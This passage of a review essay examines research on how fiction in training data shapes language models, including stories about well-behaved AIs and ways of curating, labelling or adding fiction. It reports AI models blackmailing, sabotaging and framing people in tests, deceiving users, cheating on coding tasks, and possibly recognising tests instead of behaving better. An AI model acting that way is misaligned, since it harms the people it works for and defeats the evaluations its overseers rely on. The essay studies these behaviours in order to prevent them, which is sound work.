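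Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their work. Their tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They don't claim that stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also don't know which feature of the stories helped, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

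Another gap is that the study compared training on 14 million tokens of stories with training on no stories. A fairer comparison would be a model trained on the same amount of fiction about something else, such as lighthouse keepers. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra training rather than from the AI characters.

### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Good stories can reduce blackmail even if science fiction didn't cause it, just as driving lessons can reduce accidents caused by fog.

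To test the claim, researchers would have to remove stories about dangerous AIs from pretraining, keep the news and safety research, and then run the blackmail test. Nobody seems to have done this. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filter, but it didn't separate fiction from other text, and their models were too small for a test that involves reading emails and acting on them.

The model may also have learned blackmail from stories about people. In a thriller, a clerk who is about to lose everything and finds a compromising letter in the boss's desk will probably use it. A model could predict the same of any character in that position, human or machine. Researchers could check this by replacing the AI in the test with a human employee facing dismissal and asking the model to continue the story. If the human resorts to blackmail as often as the AI does, then stories about AIs like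 HAL 9000 aren't the main source of the behavior.

If the dramatic-story explanation is right, it also limits what the improvement means. If the model treats the test as fiction, training on stories about kinder AIs may have changed only what it expects an AI to do in fiction. The model would then look safer in the test without necessarily behaving any better in an ordinary office. Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence against this, because documents about the constitution also improved scores on a broader set of alignment tests. For the stories by themselves, they report only tests built around temptations of this kind.

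### A larger test with weaker results

OpenAI's researchers had already tried something similar in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, with mostly disappointing results. They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on none of the documents. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

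On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than Tice and colleagues' models did. The differences were smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. They mostly disappeared in tests that resembled the documents less, such as tests of whether a model deceives users in realistic ChatGPT conversations, cheats on impossible coding tasks or secretly breaks rules.

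Blackmail was a partial exception, since the copy trained on good examples behaved better there than the copy trained on bad ones. The copy trained on bad examples did better on another test, which covers moral dilemmas in fields such as health and law. In the chat tests, both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on no documents about AI.

The copy trained on stories about bad AIs did not do worst, which suggests that such stories don't simply make models worse. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may draw a model's attention to ways an AI can go wrong, which could help it learn good behaviour later. They also warn that the documents might have made models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved. They don't consider either explanation established.

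This result makes the missing comparison in Anthropic's experiment more important. If documents about bad AIs can also improve behaviour, a model that improves after training on good stories may not have learned to imitate the good characters.

### Why the studies disagree

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Small and medium-sized Claude models | About the size of o4-mini |
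| Documents | 5.5 billion tokens, based on the test questions | 14 million to about 350 million tokens of stories and documents about Claude's constitution | 340 million tokens from *Alignment Pretraining* |
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | After pretraining | After pretraining |
| Post-training | Chat examples and preferences, some about safety | Chat examples, and in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training |
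| Main tests | Questions with two options | Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |
| Effect of good examples | Large | Large | Small on the questions, mostly absent elsewhere |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Tice and colleagues. Both found the same order on the same questions. Tice and colleagues didn't run the realistic tests on which OpenAI found no effect, and they might have found none either. The documents can't explain the difference, since OpenAI took its documents from the same collection, though it used far fewer. OpenAI's model also behaved better to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

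OpenAI and Anthropic both found that good examples reduced blackmail. Differences in post-training are a likely reason that their other results differ. After training on the documents, Anthropic trained its models on chat examples and, in some runs, rewards that fitted the character in the documents. OpenAI instead used mathematics and code, which did nothing to reinforce the character. Anthropic's documents also explained an AI's values at length and often used Claude's name, while OpenAI's were short scenarios about many different AIs. Because several things differed at once, the contribution of each is unknown.

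### Attempts since May 2026

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment with stories alone. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, adapted Anthropic's approach for Gemini 3 Flash. The training documents were mostly imitations of Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers in which Gemini showed good traits. Training on them improved behaviour on most of the four tests, one of which resembled the blackmail test, while training on chat examples improved it on all four.

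It took the team many weeks to get any positive results from the documents. Early versions of the model could list the traits it was supposed to have but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also found that too many documents followed the same plot, in which someone criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right all along. They suspected that this repetition confused the model, and told the document writer to avoid that plot. A model trained on many similar stories can learn their shared plot as well as, or instead of, their moral.

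*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well such lessons survive later training. The researchers invented a world in which AIs assign crews to trading voyages, and trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. In one version, the AIs followed a charter with fair rules for sharing out the work, while in the other they chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then gave the models 8,192 examples of the task in which both approaches led to the same choice.

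When the two approaches conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but changed just 164 examples, shown late in training, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, even though it had read 190 million tokens of documents and still knew the rules and endorsed them in conversation.

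Baines and colleagues also found that the documents had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced training on examples, which supports the idea that post-training accounts for part of OpenAI's result. The documents helped with rules that the later examples didn't cover, but not reliably. They helped less when they only described AIs following those rules and never showed one doing so, which is some evidence in favour of stories, since stories mostly show characters acting.

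*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises another worry, speculating that capable models will recognise such stories as fabricated and come to distrust the people who wrote them. A reply cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that the reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well the method worked. If that holds for fiction, labelling a story as invented may not stop a model from learning from it, much as labels did little to stop human readers.

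### From AI characters to human ones

For novels, the main question is whether a character has to be an AI to influence the model. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) describes experiments with stories that contain only humans. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

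The conversations were about different subjects from the stories, so the chatbot hadn't simply copied phrases. It even picked up attitudes that no character stated. In another experiment, the advisers always helped with spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they either liked or disliked the work. Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 66 percent of the time after stories in which the advisers seemed to like spreadsheets, 16 percent after stories in which they seemed to dislike them, and 43 percent after stories that suggested neither.

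The researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different harmless quirks, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. The chatbot adopted the helpful characters' quirk about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10 percent of the time. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The chatbot had learned both quirks and used the one that matched the kind of character it was playing.

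The resemblance can be subtle. Characters with a Yale sweatshirt or another sign of an elite university influenced the chatbot more than otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities. This applied to moral opinions as well as quirks. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, 55 percent of the chatbot's answers to open questions took that side, compared with 28 percent when the researchers had assigned the universities at random.

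This changes which characters in ordinary fiction seem worrying. A serial killer in a thriller is so unlike a chatbot that he may have little influence on how it behaves. A polite, competent character who deceives people for reasons the story treats as good could have more influence. Examples include a doctor who hides a diagnosis and a loyal secretary who forges a signature to save the firm. Researchers who only counted murders would miss these characters.

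The sizes of these effects may not carry over to ordinary fiction. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were only 500 to 1,000 words long and had no real plot, and the researchers say they aren't meant to resemble typical fiction. The characters also behaved far more consistently than people in novels do. A library contains honest secretaries as well as forgers, and their influences may largely cancel out. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained finished chatbots, with no later post-training to correct what they learned. A novel's influence would have to survive the training that comes after pretraining, and the experiments with AI characters give conflicting results on how much does.

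The experiments also measured the model's own behavior, preferences or moral judgments. None tested its predictions of how often people lie, keep promises or take revenge.

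## Whether and how to curate stories

Developers can curate fiction in five ways. They can remove it, filter out passages with certain content, change how much of it a model trains on, label it as fiction or add commentary, or add new stories. People who argue about curation often have only one of these methods in mind, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Suppose the training data contains a novel in which Dana has left her violent husband and is hiding in her friend Ruth's kitchen. The husband knocks, and Ruth tells him she hasn't seen Dana for weeks.

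| Option | What the developer does | What happens to Ruth's lie |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fiction | Leaves out all novels, stories and scripts | It goes, along with the rest of the novel |
| Filtering by content | Leaves out passages that show deception, for example | It goes, but a chapter about Ruth's garden stays |
| Changing the share | Uses less fiction, or more | It may stay, among fewer or more scenes like it |
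| Marking or commentary | Adds the label "novel", or a note about the scene | It stays, with a note that Ruth lied to keep Dana safe |
| Adding stories | Writes or commissions new fiction | It stays, and a new story shows a hotel receptionist who won't tell a man whether his wife is a guest |

Most readers would say Ruth is right to lie. But a company wouldn't want its chatbot to learn that it may lie whenever a lie seems likely to protect someone. The receptionist is a better example for an assistant because she protects the wife without lying.

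Almost none of the experiments on these options used fiction. Most used ordinary web pages, and others used medical text or abusive posts from an internet forum. Their results are sometimes a poor guide to what might happen with novels.

### Removing fiction or changing its share

Nobody appears to have trained a large model on everything except fiction. In the closest ablations, models trained without novels were worse at predicting scenes between people, while effects on tests of social common sense were small and inconsistent. A model that had never trained on stories would presumably also write bad ones, and users would probably notice, since about a third of the chatbot conversations in *AI Fiction in the Wild* were requests for fiction.

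Removing novels would also leave behind reviews, plot summaries and arguments about them, and models can learn from small amounts of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A model trained without novels would still learn from memoirs and advice columns that people lie to protect their friends, but it would have fewer chances to learn what someone like Ruth thinks when she hears the knock.

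Changing the share of fiction is easier, since it mostly means changing a number in the training recipe. Halving the fiction makes little difference where a text clearly resembles a story, as the example of the broken promise showed. A developer who thinks novels teach social understanding might want to double their share instead. Quality filters already change the share by accident, so developers could test several shares and compare the models' judgements about people. Nobody seems to have run this test for fiction.

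### Filtering passages by content

Early filters removed a lot of useful text. The developers of C4, a 2019 collection of web text, threw out every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally drawn up to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that only 31 percent of the excluded pages were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

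The list removed 42 percent of the pages that a classifier identified as African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists on web text.

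A word list is especially likely to remove novels, because they are long and one listed word anywhere removes the whole document. Based on totals from Dodge and colleagues, the pages that C4's list removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages it kept. A novel is around a hundred times longer than the average removed page. The list would remove a whole novel because Dana's husband swears at the door, but it would not flag him calmly promising to kill her.

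Later filters use classifiers as well as word lists, and they often disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and tested seven filters on samples of web text. Only 36 percent of the sentences that one classifier flagged as harmful were also flagged by another. The five filters meant to remove harmful text all removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men, partly because it removed many mentions of pornographic actresses. Another word list was meant to catch hate speech, but one of its five most frequent matches was "married to", a phrase common in novels about families.

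Quality filters don't solve the problem. One filter that favoured text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 45 percent of all sentences but only about 31 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the remaining text was slightly more toxic than before.

A better filter would distinguish showing harm from promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a scheme that labels text "safe", "toxic" or "topical". The topical label covers news reports about violence and academic analysis of conspiracy theories. A filter using this scheme would keep a history of domestic violence. But it isn't obvious how to label Ruth's scene, which neither reports nor analyses anything, and a story with an unreliable narrator would be even harder to label.

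Developers can also filter out specific words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested both methods by trying to stop models from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. They either removed whole documents about medicine or hid only the medical words and phrases. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model with about one thirtieth of the computing power, and as well as their largest word-filtered model with less than one seven-thousandth. Hiding words was therefore better at limiting medical knowledge, and it also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

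Deception is much harder to filter out than medicine because it has no vocabulary of its own. Suppose a furious man knocks on the door looking for Dana and is told, "I haven't seen her for weeks." This is a lie only because Dana is in the kitchen, which the reader may have learned ten pages earlier, so a filter would have to follow the plot to detect it. If the filter then hid the sentence, the model would train on a scene that doesn't show why the man leaves.

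In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful training data, much of it fiction and role-play, can pass a safety screen.

### Keeping the bad examples

Filtering is based on the assumption that a model is better off without bad examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained models of about a billion parameters on clean web text, with 4chan posts making up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. Every model got the same amount of clean text.

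Before the researchers tried to reduce toxicity, models trained on more 4chan data mostly produced more toxic output. Afterward, this pattern reversed. The researchers used a written instruction, two kinds of post-training, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

| Toxicity of output (0 to 100) | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
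|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Post-training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Post-training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a model stores concepts. If a model has seen few examples of abuse in training, its internal representation of abuse overlaps with those of other concepts, so steering it away from abuse also disturbs unrelated abilities. More examples give abuse a direction of its own, which makes it easier to detect and suppress. The benefit peaked at around 10 percent and then shrank, although Li and colleagues expect the best amount to differ between models.

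This is the best evidence for keeping undesirable text, but 4chan is a strange substitute for fiction. Insults are easy to recognise from a sentence or two, and 4chan has no equivalent of Ruth's narrator, who explains why the lie was necessary. If the same mechanism works for deception, novels should be better teaching material than forum abuse because they usually tell the reader who is lying. But they might also make deception look more attractive, which 4chan rarely does for insults.

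Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Safety Pretraining*, that removing unsafe text from the training data can make a model less safe. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text, gave them ordinary safety training, and then briefly trained them on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. Afterward, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent.

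Maini and colleagues think the second model failed because it had never learned to respond to unsafe material. That is plausible, but their strict filter also changed which subjects the model learned about, and a five-point difference between two models may be weak evidence.

### Labels, commentary and rewriting

The simplest way to mark fiction is to put its source in front of the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each page's web address before its text, which helps a model distinguish a joke about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, from his biography. Scrambled addresses served the same purpose, so the addresses helped mainly by showing the model which documents came from the same place. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that addresses helped a model learn more quickly to predict text.

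Detailed labels seem to work better than broad ones. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with detailed labels for source or quality needed only 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Broad labels made no noticeable difference. "Fiction" is a broad label, so the name of the novel or its publisher might work better. But these experiments measured how quickly models learned, not whether labels kept patterns from one genre, such as jokes, out of another, such as biographies.

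Research on whether labels affect what models learn is discouraging. *Negation Neglect* trained models on documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres, along with statements that the claims were false. The models came to believe the claims anyway, even when the documents presented them as fictitious, according to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Adding the correct fact, such as who had really won, worked better, but the models still expressed the false belief 39.9 percent of the time on average.

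A LessWrong user, gabeorosan, then tried other labels in informal experiments. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author made the model believe it significantly less. This makes sense if models have learned from ordinary text that a novelist's name implies fiction. Real novels also differ from these documents in that much other text contradicts them. Still, anyone who plans to label every story "this is fiction" should first check that the label has an effect.

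Warning labels have done better at reducing toxic output. Li and colleagues tested two ways of labeling web text by its toxicity during pretraining and then asking the model for non-toxic text. Toxicity fell from 41 to about 20 on one test, but only from 31 to between 28 and 30 on another. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages and had the model avoid text likely to contain it. The model complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests when they introduced the marker in pretraining, and about 30 percent when they introduced it only in post-training.

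#### Rewriting

Maini and colleagues also replaced harmful pages with safer versions, which amounts to filtering a text and adding a new one. Adding rewritten pages to the safest text reduced compliance from 43.8 to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1 percent, and adding articles explaining why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20 percent. The researchers added each ingredient to the previous ones, and then added the markers, so the order may have affected how much each seemed to help.

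One of their examples is a rewrite of a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The original page notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The new version is a conversation in which a mother explains to her child that some people "did very hurtful things". Its opening leaves out the town, the date and the souvenirs, and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. The rewriting program turned a factual page into fiction that isn't very good. If it rewrote Ruth's scene in the same way, it might well have someone give the husband a short talk about respect.

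#### Commentary

Adding commentary leaves the scene itself unchanged. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of values and had a language model add first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, to about 10 percent of 500 million training documents, some harmful and some not. A reflection on Ruth's scene might read, "I care about honesty, but I think Ruth was right to put her friend's safety first." The same marker introduced each reflection and, in post-training, the assistant's answers.

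A 3-billion-parameter model trained on reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Neither training on the reflections only at the end of pretraining nor skipping the harmful documents improved results on this test. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gain was only about 2 points, so the method may work better at larger scales.

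The voice of the comments mattered. In the smaller models, third-person comments and neutral summaries did little to help the model follow the list of values. A critic's note on Ruth's scene might therefore teach a model less than a reflection in the voice it will later use as an assistant. The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers in the same style, and Minder and colleagues don't know whether it would last through reinforcement learning. They trained on a general mixture of data and don't report results for fiction separately.

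### Adding new stories

Training models on stories about well-behaved AIs has reduced blackmail and similar behaviour in some tests but made little difference in others. It appears to do little harm to general ability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about AI lowered average performance on seven tests of that ability by at most 4 percentage points. Developers can also add such documents late in training, so they don't have to start again.

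Several people want developers to do more to curate the stories models learn from. Alex Turner suggested filtering out text about misaligned AIs and adding positive examples. Anthropic holds that post-training mostly selects among characters a model has already learned, and has proposed adding better AI characters to pretraining. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares current training to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history, with only the occasional uplifting tale. The comparison is a little unfair, since children's books also contain plenty of villains. Finn concedes that new stories can't anticipate every situation.

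The main doubts come from OpenAI's experiment, but Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who ran it, don't reject the approach. They suggest that they may have used too few documents and that the effects might last longer if a model trains on such stories earlier. They also speculate that undesirable text can be useful in the right context, which is closer to Li and colleagues' view than to Finn's.

None of this work tried to improve a model's picture of ordinary people. A story about an honest receptionist may teach an assistant how to behave, but it can't teach the assistant how many receptionists are honest. Survey results would be a better addition than stories for that purpose.

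### Objections to curation and replies

Supporters of curation start from the premise that bad examples do more harm than good. Critics reply that a model can't recognise deception without having learned about it. A chatbot that can't tell when a character like Ruth is lying won't notice when a user's new boyfriend is lying either. Li and colleagues' results support this objection, at least for insults.

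Rathi and Radford found some evidence against this objection. Models that had never trained on medical words learned to refuse medical questions better than ordinary models did. But these models only had to notice unfamiliar words. They struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which is more like telling a kind lie from a cruel one. A better reply is that the objection applies only to removing and filtering text, because adding labels, commentary or new stories keeps stories about liars in the training data.

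Curation also requires someone, or some program, to tell good stories from bad ones. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to books that won a Pulitzer Prize. The filter rated the prize-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction, and it rated unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones. The prizes aren't a neutral standard either, since 84 percent of the winners in the century up to 2016 were white and 84 percent were men.

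Harm may be easier to score than literary merit, but the disagreement between filters suggests that it isn't easy. Scoring errors do less damage when developers add text than when they remove it, because a clumsy comment leaves a novel intact for the model to learn from, while a filter that misjudges the novel deletes it. The case for adding text is therefore stronger when stories are harder to judge.

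Even if the judging were accurate, a few employees of a few companies would be choosing a moral canon for more than a billion people. This hardly matters for some material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters that remove child abuse material and biological weapons instructions from training data, since no developer gains from including them. There is no such agreement about *Lolita*, or about romances in which a suitor wins the heroine over by persisting.

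Commentary makes the problem worse, because somebody has to decide what the comments will say. Models trained from the start on Minder and colleagues' reflections ranked truthfulness and justice above fourteen other values, including care. They might rate Ruth less favorably than most readers do. Someone who believes loyalty to friends comes first could reasonably object to millions of comments that suggest otherwise.

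The usual reply is that companies already choose stories, only less openly. A filter that favours educational pages reduces the share of creative writing, and no one defends this as a moral decision because no one intended it as one. This is a good argument for telling the public which filters a company uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers now say little about theirs. It is a weaker argument for choosing a canon, because a deliberate choice might introduce biases that all point the same way, which accidental biases don't.

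New stories may make models naive or uniform. If developers have language models write the stories, many will reuse the same elements, such as a man called Elias and a lighthouse. The morals could become just as repetitive, since models already draw a narrower range of morals from novels than people do. And a model that has learned mainly from characters who tell the truth might believe a husband who falsely says that he only wants to talk.

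Uniformity is a serious problem, although developers could reduce it by hiring human writers or rejecting stories with familiar plots. Naivety is less likely as long as the new stories are a small addition to a body of fiction that already contains many liars. The new stories needn't be cheerful anyway, since a story about someone who sees through a liar has to include a convincing one.

The last objection is that post-training may be a cheaper way to produce a well-behaved assistant than curating stories. In the experiments with AI characters, a small amount of late training could greatly improve a model's behaviour, or undo most of what it had learned from documents. A developer can also change post-training in days, whereas changing pretraining means training the model again.

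In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Roland Aydin and colleagues reply that by the time post-training begins, the chance to give a model robust values may have passed. Three of them later worked on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which offers some support for this view. In its experiments, varying the share of safety examples in post-training between 0 and 60 percent barely changed results on the moral dilemmas, so most of the improvement there came from pretraining. But for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, a 5 percent share of safety examples brought most of the benefit.

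Post-training therefore looks like a more efficient way to teach rules about what to refuse. It is less clear that post-training can give a model sound judgement in situations its developers didn't foresee, which stories are supposed to help with.

### What would justify each option

Removing fiction from training data would be worthwhile only if models applied characters' habits to real people, post-training failed to correct this, other texts taught social understanding nearly as well as novels do, and users accepted worse stories. Nobody has shown that any of these conditions holds for current models.

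Filtering passages would need a program that can tell a story that endorses cruelty from one that only shows it, even when the narrator is lying. The harm done by the passages it removed would also have to outweigh their value as examples of what to avoid. Filtering might be worthwhile for a few extreme texts, where the judgement is easy and little is lost.

Changing the share of fiction in the training data is so easy to try that even a small benefit would justify it. The change would have to improve how a model judges people in plainly factual situations, because changing only how it continues thrillers wouldn't help anyone. The best share would also have to be the same across models, or developers would have to search for it again each time.

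Labels are worthwhile only if a model uses them to decide how far a lesson applies, and keeps applying those limits in conversations without labels. Commentary is more expensive because a language model has to write millions of notes. It is worthwhile only if its advantage persists in larger models and after reinforcement learning, and if the developer is willing to publish and defend the values it expresses.

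New stories would be worth paying for only if they improved a model's behaviour in realistic work more than the same amount of unrelated fiction would, and more than spending the same money on post-training would. If the aim is instead to correct a model's picture of how people behave, the stories would also have to do this better than a table of survey results, which is much cheaper to produce.
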